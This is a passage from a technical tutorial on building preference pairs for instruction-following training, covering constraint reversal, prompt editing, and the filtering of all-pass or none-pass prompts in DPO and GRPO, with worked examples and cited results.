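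| Limit added to the prompt | Who obeys it | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 150 words | both | the 120-word one, as before |
| fewer than 60 words | only the shorter | the 45-word one |
| fewer than 30 words | neither | the limit doesn't decide |

This requires only a word count, with no new sampling. It also counteracts the known tendency of human and model judges to favour long answers. In the second row, the chosen response is the description that the judge ranked lower. That is acceptable if the shop needs a short text, but the developer should exclude pairs in which the shorter answer is wrong or empty, because they would teach the model that any short answer is good enough.

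The same two texts can now appear in the data twice, with opposite labels. These labels don't contradict each other because the prompts differ.

### Reversing the constraints a response broke

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) take a response that breaks some of the prompt's constraints and replace each broken constraint with its opposite. The response then satisfies every constraint in the new prompt, so it can be the chosen response in a preference pair.

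Two of the sampled bicycle descriptions, F and G, show how this works. F has 91 words and contains "compact". G has 72 words and adds a third JSON key, "price". Each satisfies two of the four constraints, so their soft scores are equal and they form no pair under the original prompt. Reversing the two constraints that F broke gives this prompt:

> Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website. Answer in valid JSON with the keys title and body, use at least 60 words, use only lower-case letters, and use the word compact at least once.

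F now satisfies all four constraints. G still has the wrong keys and lacks the word "compact", so F beats it by a margin of 2. If we instead reverse the constraints that G broke, we get a second pair in which G is the chosen response.

In terms of the original checkers' verdicts $v_i$, the margin after reversal is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ:

$$g(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|v_i(y) - v_i(y')\big|$$

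The ordinary margin subtracts totals, so differences in opposite directions cancel, whereas reversal makes them add together. Huang, Lin and colleagues also change the DPO loss by subtracting $\gamma g$ inside the logistic function, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. This pushes the model toward a larger gap between responses that differ on more constraints.

The method works even when no response is perfect. The six failing bicycle descriptions all break different sets of constraints, so any two can be paired, and each of the 15 combinations gives two pairs. In Huang, Lin and colleagues' data, five samples were enough to build a pair with a perfect chosen response for 59% of requests with fewer than five constraints, but for only 23% of requests with five or more. Reversal can build pairs for most of the remaining requests. It fails when all the responses pass, or when they all break the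 same constraints.

They tested the method on two benchmarks of multi-turn conversation. SysBench measures whether a model keeps to standing instructions over five turns, and Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns. These are the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | SysBench | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.12 | 66.56 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 62.53 | 66.66 |
| Reversed pairs, γ = 0 | 65.47 | 68.13 |
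| Reversed pairs, γ = 0.05 | 67.12 | 69.18 |

The reported gains over DPO, found by comparing the last row with the second, are 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. The SysBench gain is probably somewhat too high. Huang, Lin and colleagues tried six values of γ, and the five not used for the reported result gave SysBench scores between 65.06 and 66.10, so about three points is a safer estimate. The reversed set had 20,000 pairs and the ordinary set 5,000, but the extra data doesn't explain the gain. Training on only 5,000 reversed pairs still gave an average of 66.2 on SysBench.

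GPT-4o-mini produced their labels by judging each constraint, and a language model wrote the reversals. In an audit of 500 reversed constraints, 85.2% were rated perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable, and 8.4% unacceptable. The remaining 2.4% were constraints with no opposite. A typical error turned "end with an exclamation mark" into "end with a period", although a response ending in a question mark violates both. The instructions to the reversing model also wrongly give "at most three" as the opposite of "at least three", since a response with exactly three satisfies both.

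Negating constraints in code avoids these errors. If a checker returns $v_i$, the checker for the opposite constraint returns $1 - v_i$. A developer can write the matching wording once for each constraint type, so the opposite of "fewer than 60 words" is always "at least 60 words".

A logically correct reversal can still be an unnatural request. For G, the exact opposite of the JSON constraint is "do not answer in valid JSON with exactly the keys title and body", which no shop would ask for. Numeric limits and rules about single words still sound natural when reversed, but most format rules don't.

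### Why opposite labels help

Opposite labels counter the tendency of sampled pairs to teach brevity whatever the limit. Suppose the data contain a short and a long response under "fewer than 60 words", and the same two under "at least 60 words" with the labels exchanged. A model that ignores the prompt gives the shorter response the same lead, $\Delta$, in both cases. Its total loss on the two pairs is

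$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, where it equals $2\log 2$, the value before training, so favouring short text can't reduce it below that. To reduce it, the model has to use the word limit in the prompt, because nothing else distinguishes the two pairs.

*IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds such pairs by changing the prompt first. Starting from a prompt $x_1$ and a good response $y_1$, a large model adds, deletes or revises constraints until $y_1$ no longer complies. The model then writes a response $y_2$ to the new prompt $x_2$. *IOPO* keeps $y_2$ only if a model judge gives it full marks. In the bicycle example, $x_1$ could require "fewer than 60 words" and $x_2$ "at least 60 words".

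They also combine the two comparisons in one loss. Let $\Delta_1$ be the lead of $y_1$ over $y_2$ under $x_1$, and $\Delta_2$ the lead of $y_2$ over $y_1$ under $x_2$, both measured as in DPO. The two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_1) - \log\sigma(\Delta_2), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IOPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_1 + \Delta_2)$$

In the IOPO loss, a preference for one text over the other cancels exactly if it is the same under both prompts. But a large lead under one prompt can also offset a wrong ranking under the other. If $\Delta_1$ is 3 and $\Delta_2$ is −1, the IOPO loss is only 0.13, while the DPO loss is 1.36, nearly all of it from the wrong ranking.

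The experiments suggest that the crossed pairs matter more than the new loss. These are strict per-prompt accuracies on IFEval:

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 74.3% |
| DPO, one prompt per pair | 52.7% | 71.5% |
| DPO on the crossed pairs | 56.7% | 77.9% |
| IOPO | 59.9% | 78.2% |

Switching from ordinary to crossed pairs accounts for 6.4 of the 6.7 points between DPO and IOPO for Llama, and 4.0 of the 7.2 points for Qwen. The ordinary pairs were a weak baseline, however, because Zhang and colleagues had asked a large model to write deliberately worse answers as the rejected responses. IOPO needs twice as much memory as DPO because it processes four prompt–response combinations at once. A developer can start with crossed pairs and the ordinary DPO loss.

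### Changing a limit by degrees

A reversed constraint shares no valid responses with the original. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* adds milder changes. A language model edits one constraint at a time so that the set of valid responses to the new prompt contains the old set, falls within it, partly overlaps it, or shares nothing with it.

The bicycle word limit allows all four. Responses A, B and D have 38, 57 and 83 words and satisfy the other three constraints. The table shows the pairs they form, leaving out any response that satisfies neither prompt:

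| New limit | Pairs under "fewer than 60" | Pairs under the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 50 | none | A over B |
| fewer than 90 | A over D, B over D | none |
| 40 to 90 words | A over D, B over D | B over A, D over A |
| at least 60 | A over D, B over D | D over A, D over B |

In the first row, A and B both pass the original prompt, so they form a pair only when the limit is tightened. The third row includes the pair B over A. B satisfies both prompts, so the model has to learn where the new limit begins. Some constraints don't allow every kind of change. "Answer in JSON" has no partly overlapping version, and the language model can narrow it only by adding a condition, such as a single top-level key.

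Unlike dropping constraints, this method verifies the chosen responses, using code to check each constraint. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with DPO on 12,000 pairs of responses written by DeepSeek v3.1. Training used 433 IFEval prompts, and testing used the other 108. Per-prompt accuracy rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, compared with 75.7% after training on pairs from ordinary sampling.

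That comparison is less clear than it looks because, for ordinary sampling, DeepSeek wrote the chosen responses and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, which rewards copying DeepSeek's style. The edited prompts also gave the model many new versions of the constraint types in the test. On IFBench, which has different types, edited prompts raised the score less, from 26.5% to 32.0%, while ordinary sampling lowered it to 24.8%. When Qwen wrote its own responses during training, edited prompts raised its IFEval accuracy only to 76.9%.

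Leaving out any one kind of change lowered the 90.7% by 4.8 to 7.8 points. Leaving out the prompts with no valid responses in common caused the largest drop. The ranking of the four kinds is uncertain because there were only 108 test prompts, but the drops suggest that a mixture works better than reversal alone.

### Writing a prompt for the failed response

A mechanical reversal describes a failed response only loosely. F has 91 words, and "at least 60 words" would fit a 500-word text just as well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, have a language model write a new prompt that describes what the response actually did:

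> Write the text for a folding bicycle on a shop website, as JSON with the keys title and body. Use 80 to 100 words, all in lower case, and describe the bicycle as compact.

F is the chosen response to this prompt. The rejected response is a corrected version of F that has fewer than 60 words and does not contain the word "compact". Under the original prompt, the labels are reversed.

For the corrected version, a teacher model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes feedback on which constraints the response broke and how to fix the violations. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then uses this feedback to rewrite its response, so it writes both texts in the pair. The pair enters the data only if the rewrite satisfies every constraint.

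The second pair has to pass more tests. The teacher excludes responses with factual errors or missing content, since no sensible request would make them right. It then checks that the new prompt reads like a real request, doesn't give away the answer, and clearly favours the failed response over the corrected one. Wang, Lu and colleagues started from 2,000 of the training prompts that Pyatkin and colleagues released:

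| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 2,000 |
| Responses, three per prompt | 6,000 |
| Responses that satisfied some constraints but not all | 3,420 |
| Responses among these that satisfied at least half | 2,428 |
| Pairs under the original prompt | 1,443 |
| Candidates for a pair under a new prompt | 316 |
| Accepted pairs under a new prompt | 282 |
| Total pairs | 1,725 |

About 59% of the near misses produced an ordinary pair, and fewer than 12% also produced one under a new prompt. Most potential pairs under a new prompt were lost before the final check, which accepted 282 of 316 candidates. Building the data took about 2,500 calls to the teacher, far more effort per pair than running checkers on extra samples.

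The small number of new-prompt pairs had a large effect on how the model ranked responses. Wang, Lu and colleagues held out 146 pairs of responses, each with an original and a new prompt. They measured how often training had raised the correct response relative to the other, per token:

| Training data | Correct under the original prompt | Correct under the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
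| Ordinary pairs, 282 of them repeated | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary pairs and 282 mechanical reversals | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Ordinary pairs and 282 with newly written prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

The most important figure is the 6.8%, which means that after training on ordinary pairs, the model almost always disfavoured the failed text, even under a prompt that the text obeyed. It had learned more about which text to avoid than about which constraint the text broke. Mechanical reversal corrected some of this, and new prompts corrected more. The comparison favours the new prompts because the same process wrote the test prompts, but prompts written by a second teacher model gave nearly the same result.

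Ordinary pairs also increased the average length of IFBench responses from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, while the new-prompt pairs increased it to 2,565. On the third turn of Multi-IF, ordinary pairs lowered the score from 69.45 to 66.14, and the combined data raised it to 70.48.

On IFBench, the model trained on the combined data scored 35.46, the untrained model 33.63, and the model trained with mechanical reversals 32.61. The model trained with reversals did worse than the untrained one, but with about 300 test prompts, gaps of one or two points could be chance. On IFEval, the main run scored 90.27, but three repeat runs averaged 88.83, compared with 87.79 for ordinary pairs.

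Newly written prompts can still be odd. In one example, the model was asked to name the country with the world's largest clock and instead described the largest country. The new prompt asks about the largest country but also requires the answer to open with "Grandfather," in English and continue in Ukrainian. Annotators who read 200 held-out prompts found 91% natural and agreed with the intended preference in 99% of cases. They found 83% of the second teacher's prompts natural.

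### When to edit instead of sampling

When sampling gives no pair, the right edit depends on whether all the responses passed or all of them failed. If all passed, the developer needs a rejected response, and dropping a constraint or tightening a limit can produce one. If all failed, reversing a constraint or widening a limit can turn one of the failures into a chosen response. Dropping a constraint doesn't help in this case, because there is still no passing response to the original prompt.

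For checkable constraints, changing the numbers is the most practical option. If all the bicycle descriptions pass and two of them have 38 and 57 words, a limit of 50 makes the longer one fail. If all of them fail and two otherwise correct ones have 83 and 104 words, a limit of 90 lets the shorter one pass. The developer changes one number in the prompt and its record, then runs the same checkers again, without a teacher model or new samples. The new prompt is as natural as the original.

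Edited pairs are less suitable as a replacement for sampled ones. A model that always passes under "fewer than 60 words" may also always pass under "fewer than 50", so the edited pair may correct a mistake the model wouldn't make. Sampling a few responses to the edited prompt would show whether the model makes that mistake. When some responses to the original prompt pass and others fail, the sampled pair is the better starting point, and an edited prompt with the opposite label can be added to it.

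## Dropping prompts where all or no samples pass

Once the checkers have run, each prompt has N responses, and m of them satisfy every constraint. The filter keeps a prompt only if m lies strictly between 0 and N:

```
for each prompt:
    m = number of its N responses with a hard score of 1
    save m and N with the prompt
    if m == 0 or m == N: drop the prompt
    otherwise: keep it
```

The bicycle prompt stays because two of its eight samples pass and six fail. A preference pair needs a passing response to choose and a failing one to reject, so a prompt where all or no samples pass can't supply a pair. The missing response can't come from another prompt, because the DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

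The dropped prompts would add nothing to the loss, so DPO produces the same model whether the developer deletes them or leaves them in the file. The developer does lose the compute used to sample them and whatever the model could have learned from them. The remaining prompts are also a different mix from the original set.

The saved counts also help with debugging. If most of the none-pass or all-pass prompts share one constraint type, its checker may be faulty or, in the all-pass case, the constraint may be too easy.

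### Online training skips the same prompts

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, so when all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Koyluoglu (2026) calls these zero-variance groups and proves in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* that when $m$ of $N$ responses pass, the total size of the advantages is proportional to $\sqrt{m(N-m)}$. This is zero when none or all pass, and it rises steeply from either end. One pass in eight gives 66% of the total that four passes give, so one response that differs from the rest is enough to make a prompt useful.

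A zero-variance group can still affect GRPO through the penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 competition math problems (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program computes). On each problem, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either passed all 512 attempts or failed all 512. During training on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, which mainly kept the model near its starting point. In DPO, the reference model enters the loss only through pairs, so a prompt without a pair has no effect.

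DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO, removes these groups during training through dynamic sampling. As Koyluoglu describes, DAPO generates responses for more prompts than it needs, drops the groups whose rewards are all the same, and continues until the batch is full. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, explain that this keeps the effective batch size stable. Otherwise, a batch of 64 prompts might contain 30 useful ones at one step and 40 at the next.

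Dynamic sampling roughly doubles the number of responses generated. In a mathematics experiment by Koyluoglu, DAPO dropped half of its groups and generated 137 responses per step to fill a batch of 64. Accuracy reached 42.5%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary GRPO and 37.5% before training. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on six mathematics benchmarks. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.0 with dynamic sampling, using 1.26 million responses, and 37.0 without it, using 573,000. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6 with dynamic sampling and 45.2 without it.

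DAPO tests each prompt with the current model, while a pipeline for fixed pairs usually tests it once, before training. Koyluoglu also tried such a one-off filter, again with GRPO. Removing every problem that the untrained model had solved zero or eight times out of eight reduced the pool from 37,970 problems to 18,454. Accuracy rose to 41.2% with no extra responses during training. But 18% of the groups in training still had zero variance, partly because the model had changed and partly because eight samples give only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty.

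### The chance that a prompt survives

Let p be the prompt's pass rate, the probability that one sampled response satisfies every constraint. If the N samples are independent, they all pass with probability $p^N$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. These two outcomes exclude each other, so the filter keeps the prompt with probability

$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Pass rate p | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
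|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.570 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.570 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.077 | 0.474 |

The table is symmetric because a rare failure is as useful for making a pair as a rare success. When p is very small, the chance of getting a pair is close to N times p, so doubling the number of samples nearly doubles that chance.

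Independence is a safe assumption when one model writes each response separately with the same settings. It fails for tree search, where responses share their beginnings. With a pool of models, the samples are independent but have different pass rates, so the two powers become products of the individual pass rates and of the individual failure rates. If four responses come from a model that passes 90% of the time and four from one that passes 10% of the time, the filter keeps the prompt more than 99.9% of the time. Most of the resulting pairs would contrast the strong model's response with the weak model's, which teaches style as much as following the constraints.

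The formula applies to a single prompt, and using a data set's average pass rate instead can give a badly wrong answer. In Koyluoglu's main experiment, the average was 39%, for which the formula predicts that 2% of groups of eight have zero variance. The actual share was 48%, because pass rates varied widely across problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 34.3% of the problems and passed all eight on 17.1%. For the same reason, increasing the group size reduced the share of zero-variance groups only slowly, from 62% with four samples to 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

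Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, checked the formula against real training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 competition mathematics problems, using GRPO with groups of eight. An earlier study had sorted 901 of these problems into easy, learnable and "unlearnable" ones. The unlearnable ones were hard problems that the model sometimes solved but hardly seemed to improve on. Over five runs, each problem came up about seven times per run, and zero variance made many of these appearances useless:

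| Group | Problems | Appearances discarded | Useful appearances per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 156 | 68.2% | 2.14 |
| Learnable | 159 | 53.2% | 3.13 |
| Easy | 586 | 21.3% | 5.26 |

Chakma and colleagues put each problem's pass rate before training into the formula and compared the result with the share of the problem's appearances that were useful. The correlation was 0.819, which is a good fit given that pass rates changed during training and each problem came up only a few times.

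The model may not learn from a prompt even if the filter keeps it. Of the 156 unlearnable problems, 35 had at least as many useful appearances as the average learnable problem, yet the model improved on them slowly.

### "None pass" is not a property of the prompt

If a model passes a prompt 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that all of its samples fail at N = 8 and a 53% chance at N = 64. Even if it passes a quarter of the time, there is a 10% chance that all of its samples fail at N = 8. The label "none pass" therefore depends on the model and the number of samples, N, as well as the prompt.

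Chakma and colleagues calculated how well such labels would repeat across two independent rounds of sampling. They flagged every problem with an observed pass rate of 10% or less, which at N = 8 means that no sample passed. With eight samples, they predicted that both rounds would flag 63% of the problems flagged by at least one. About 40 samples would raise this share to 80%, and a projected 242 would raise it to 90%. When they measured the share with 40 samples, it was 85%.

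They had set aside 218 problems because the model never solved them during at least one training run. In a later test with 128 samples per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

A prompt's label can also change as the model trains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* trained a separate copy of a model on each of ten problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight. On four problems, the average reward rose from 0.00 to at least 0.98, while on three it stayed at zero. Another problem started with an average reward of 0.43, so its eight failures were probably bad luck.

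### How much there is to rescue

Before using compute to recover dropped prompts, a developer should consider how much the model could gain from them. Chakma and colleagues removed 218 problems that were hard for the model in all five of their runs. These were 21% of the problems but made up only 5% of the expected useful appearances, since the model almost never solved them. After training without them, the model's accuracy on 500 held-out problems was 31.2%, compared with 31.4% after training on all the problems. The experiment could not detect differences much smaller than one percentage point, but a large loss from removing these problems is unlikely.

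Training on hard problems can also harm a model once a few answers pass. In the one-problem experiments, a final answer with no reasoning earned full reward on a geometry problem. Over 58 training steps, the model's average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems dropped from 65.0% to 48.4%. Constraint prompts carry the same risk when the only passing responses are degenerate, such as JSON with one letter in each field. Someone should read the rare passing responses before they are used as the chosen responses in preference pairs.

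These results come from mathematics, where an answer is simply right or wrong. Constraint prompts may repay the effort better, because a response that fails can still satisfy three constraints out of four. The main options differ in which prompts they can rescue:

| Option | None-pass prompts | All-pass prompts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-score pairs | many | none | the chosen response breaks a constraint |
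| More samples | some | some | compute, and more checker errors |
| Stronger sampling model | many | none | text the trained model might never write |
| Edited constraints | most | many | a different prompt |
| Retesting after training | some | few | another round of sampling |

### Pairs from soft scores

With soft scores, a prompt yields a pair whenever two of its responses satisfy different numbers of constraints. Let $q_j$ be the probability that a response satisfies exactly $j$ of the $k$ constraints. A prompt gives no pair only if all N responses have the same $j$, so

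$$P(\text{kept}) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k} q_j^N$$

Suppose a prompt has four constraints and the model meets each independently with probability 1/2. A response then has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting all four. With eight samples, the hard-score filter keeps the prompt 40% of the time, while soft scores produce a preference pair more than 99.9% of the time.

Real responses to the same prompt tend to break the same constraints, so the actual gain is smaller. In the training set that Yamashita and colleagues used, soft scores still made 2.7 times as many prompts usable as hard scores did, without extra sampling.

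Kim and colleagues' margin experiments suggest that an imperfect chosen response does little harm. This evidence comes from instruction following, so soft-score pairs are the best first choice for prompts where no samples pass. They can't be built for prompts where all samples pass, because those responses all have the maximum score.

Partial credit is more limited in mathematics, but Zhang and Stratos give a wrong answer a reward of 0.1 if it is in the required box. They treat the highest-scoring answers to each problem as the good ones, so the model can still learn to use the box from problems it never solves.

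### More samples, or more prompts

A developer who wants perfect chosen responses can keep sampling a prompt until it has at least one pass and one failure. The expected number of samples is

$$\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - 1$$

Getting at least one pass and one failure takes an average of 3 samples at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 100 at 0.01 or 0.99. Prompts with middling pass rates need few samples, and a cap of perhaps 64 limits sampling for the rest. Koyluoglu describes a similar reinforcement-learning method, Reinforce-Ada, which samples in rounds until a prompt has enough correct and incorrect answers or reaches a cap.

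Chakma and colleagues tested a related rule for labelling problems by difficulty. The rule took between 8 and 64 samples per problem and stopped once the label was statistically clear. It needed 20.3 samples on average, compared with 32 under a fixed rule, and its labels differed from those of a much larger reference sample on 4.9% of problems instead of 6.7%. The accuracy of the trained models changed by less than 0.8 points, so the benefit was mostly saved compute.

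They also found that pooling samples works better than judging them in separate batches. Two rounds of 128 pooled samples agreed on 88% of the flagged problems. When each round was instead split into four batches of 32 and a problem had to count as hard in every batch, agreement dropped to 79%. When topping up an undecided prompt, a developer should therefore add the new samples to the old ones and apply the rule to the total.

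Sampling more responses also creates more chances for a checker error. Suppose the model can never satisfy all four constraints of a prompt, but 40% of its responses break only one. If each checker is wrong 2% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one of these near misses falsely passes is 6% at N = 8 and 38% at N = 64. A single pass among many failures is therefore worth checking by hand.

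If the generator can supply new prompts at almost no cost, they are often a better use of compute. Suppose the budget is 64,000 responses:

| Pass rate of every prompt | Mixed prompts from 1,000 prompts, N = 64 | Mixed prompts from 8,000 prompts, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 474 | 618 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7,938 |

Using more prompts is better in both rows, and much better for prompts of medium difficulty. Taking more samples per prompt still makes sense if prompts are limited, the developer wants pairs with a wide margin, or the data must include certain hard constraints.

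### A stronger model or an edited prompt

A stronger sampling model raises the pass rate. If it passes 30% of the time and the model being trained passes 1%, the chance of a mixed prompt at N = 8 rises from 8% to 94%. But its responses are off-policy, so the rejected ones may contain mistakes that the model being trained doesn't make. A stronger model also turns some mixed prompts into all-pass ones, so it should sample only the prompts where every sample from the model being trained failed.

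The developer can instead edit the prompt, for instance by reversing the constraints that a failed response broke. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tried something similar with mathematics problems that the model had failed eight times. Each rewritten problem gave the original answer, hid one of the numbers in the question and asked for that number. After training on the rewritten problems, the model averaged 36.9% on five benchmarks. That is five or six points higher than after training on the original problems, depending on which of the paper's two sets of scores for the originals is right. One of those sets is identical to the paper's scores for the untrained model.

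### Retesting as the model improves

A prompt that gives no pair now may give one after some training. Even on the "unlearnable" problems of Chakma and colleagues, the average pass rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points over 120 training steps. If a prompt's pass rate rises from 5% to 17%, its chance of being kept by the filter at N = 8 rises from 34% to 77%. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the queries changed from zero variance to mixed results during training.

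A developer using fixed pairs can reuse dropped prompts only by working in rounds, training on the first set of pairs and then sampling the dropped prompts again with the new model. Prompts where no samples passed are the better candidates, since training raises pass rates and a prompt where all samples passed will usually stay that way. Some prompts that had both passing and failing samples will now have only passing ones and can be dropped.

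Liang and colleagues built a method for choosing which prompts to retest. It puts new prompts and those with all-pass or none-pass results into an "explore" pool. To choose among them, it estimates each prompt's pass rate from the results of prompts with similar internal representations in the model. It favours prompts with estimates near 50% and those it has tried less often. With the same number of responses as ordinary GRPO, the method raised the average mathematics score from 37.0 to 39.2 for the smaller model and from 45.2 to 47.5 for the larger one. Both scores were higher than with dynamic sampling, which used about twice as many responses.

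For constraint prompts, the hidden record allows a simpler estimate. A developer could multiply the current pass rates of each prompt's constraint types, then retest the prompts with the highest products. The estimate ignores interactions between constraints but needs no extra sampling.

Dropping prompts permanently is riskier. Zhang and Stratos remove a problem for good once more than 80% of its answers are correct. With eight samples, that means seven or eight correct answers, so a problem with a true pass rate of 60% has an 11% chance of being removed each time it is sampled. They found this acceptable in their setting, where the supply of problems was large.

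### A narrower band

The plain rule keeps a prompt even if only one of its responses differs from the rest. One reason to be stricter is that the difference may come from a checker error. Suppose the model answers a prompt with four constraints perfectly every time, but each checker wrongly fails 2% of good responses. With eight samples, there are 32 checks, and the chance that at least one is wrong is 48%. Nearly half of such prompts would therefore be kept when they should be dropped, and the rejected response in each pair would be a perfect one.

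Requiring at least two passes and two failures lowers that figure from 48% to 12%, but it also discards many good prompts. With eight samples, a prompt with a 10% pass rate has a 19% chance of being kept, down from 57%. Since false failures are more common than false passes, a developer could apply the stricter rule only to easy prompts by requiring two failures but only one pass.

Zhang and Stratos also cut only the easy end, but much further in. Their method, ReNCE, samples eight answers to a problem and trains the model to prefer each of the best answers to all the others, using a log-ratio like the one in DPO. It keeps a problem only if at least one answer but no more than half of them are among the best. They compared this with the plain rule, both for ReNCE and for DAPO, by training Qwen3-4B and averaging its scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

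| Problems kept | ReNCE | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| All except all-pass and none-pass | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| At most 50% correct | 63.0 | 61.5 |

The cut raised ReNCE's score by 4.1 points but did not improve DAPO's. About two thirds of ReNCE's gain comes from two exams with only 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With the plain rule, however, ReNCE improved at first and then got worse, and Zhang and Stratos saw similar instability when they trained with DPO on fresh samples. That version of DPO averaged 57.8 with the plain rule. In a separate experiment with the 50% cut, a DPO-style loss on pairs scored 60.2, although other training settings also differed.

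They suggest that problems with mostly correct answers give a weak contrast and add noise. False failures could be part of that noise, because they make up a larger share of the rejected answers when nearly all answers are right. If so, the cut might also help with constraint prompts, particularly where the checkers are unreliable. The boundary is imprecise, since with eight samples, a problem that the model solves half the time falls outside the band in 37% of cases.

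Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Variance* for keeping problems with pass rates near 0 or 1. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two problems, one that it usually solved and one that it rarely solved. They call putting both prompts in the same batch "pairing", which is unrelated to pairing chosen and rejected responses. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, rare outcomes get large advantages. With one pass in eight, the passing answer gets 2.65 and each failing one gets −0.38. With seven passes, the failing answer gets −2.65 and each passing one gets 0.38. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward rare successes on the hard problem and away from rare failures on the easy one.

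On the AIME 2025 exam, the model trained on the easy and hard problems solved 22.2% of the problems in at least one of eight attempts. Training on two problems with highly variable results gave 16.8%. But the untrained model already scored 21.5%, so most of the gap comes from the variable problems making the model worse. Training on the easy and hard problems with ordinary GRPO gave only 16.3%. Pang and colleagues credit the difference to their modified version of GRPO, which changes the penalty for wrong answers, but their formulas show that dividing by the standard deviation almost cancels this change. Chance may explain much of the result. On a second contest, AMC23, training on the easy and hard problems gave better results than training on the variable ones with either version of GRPO (81.3% and 80.6%, against 77.9%).

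An experiment with two mathematics problems is weak evidence about a data set of 48,000 constraint prompts, and DPO doesn't give rare outcomes extra weight in this way. The ReNCE result is more relevant because ReNCE's loss resembles DPO's. If the developer has saved m and N for every prompt, they can try the 50% cut without new samples by running training a second time on a subset of the same pairs.

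## How the filter changes the data

Dropping prompts where all or no samples pass changes the composition of the data as well as its size. The share of prompts kept varies with constraint type, k and difficulty, and these differences depend on the model that generated the samples.

### A worked example

Pyatkin and colleagues report accuracy by kind of constraint for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, before and after they trained it with GRPO on checkable constraints. Rounded, their figures can serve as pass rates for a weaker and a stronger sampling model:

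| Kind of constraint | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Keywords | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Length | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Sentences | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Format, keyword and length constraints come from IFEval. Sentence constraints, which set conditions on individual sentences, come from IFBench.

Suppose a developer writes 1,200 prompts at each of k = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and uses every combination of the four kinds equally often. That makes 4,800 prompts, and each kind appears in 3,000 of them. If the model meets each constraint independently, a prompt's pass rate is the product of the rates for its constraints. A prompt with all four kinds has a pass rate of 0.94 × 0.79 × 0.69 × 0.13 = 0.067 with the weaker model and 0.31 with the stronger one. With eight samples per prompt, the filter keeps these numbers on average:

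| Prompts | Before | Kept, weaker model | Kept, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1,200 | 858 (71%) | 599 (50%) |
| k = 2 | 1,200 | 924 (77%) | 933 (78%) |
| k = 3 | 1,200 | 750 (62%) | 1,090 (91%) |
| k = 4 | 1,200 | 509 (42%) | 1,138 (95%) |
| with a format constraint | 3,000 | 1,747 (58%) | 2,366 (79%) |
| with a keyword constraint | 3,000 | 1,857 (62%) | 2,461 (82%) |
| with a length constraint | 3,000 | 1,873 (62%) | 2,587 (86%) |
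| with a sentence constraint | 3,000 | 1,513 (50%) | 2,873 (96%) |
| all prompts | 4,800 | 3,040 (63%) | 3,760 (78%) |

With the weaker model, most of the dropped prompts are hard ones, and no samples pass for about 1,490 of the 1,760. Prompts with four constraints fall from 25% of the data to 17%, and prompts with a sentence constraint fall from 62.5% to 50%. The filter also removes some very easy prompts. When a format constraint is the only constraint, all eight samples pass 61% of the time, which is why the filter keeps prompts with one constraint less often than prompts with two.

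The stronger model reverses the pattern. Only about 130 prompts have no passing samples, but over 900 have all samples passing, and most of those have a single constraint. After filtering, four-constraint prompts grow from 25% of the data to 30%, while one-constraint prompts fall to 16%. Sentence constraints go from the lowest survival rate of the four kinds to the highest. Only 8% of prompts with a lone format constraint survive the filter.

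The filter moves difficulty toward the middle in both cases, raising the average pass rate from 32% to 38% with the weaker model and lowering it from 55% to 46% with the stronger one. A developer who balances the prompt set before sampling will therefore not get a balanced set of pairs, and switching to a better sampling model can turn a shortage of hard prompts into a shortage of easy ones.

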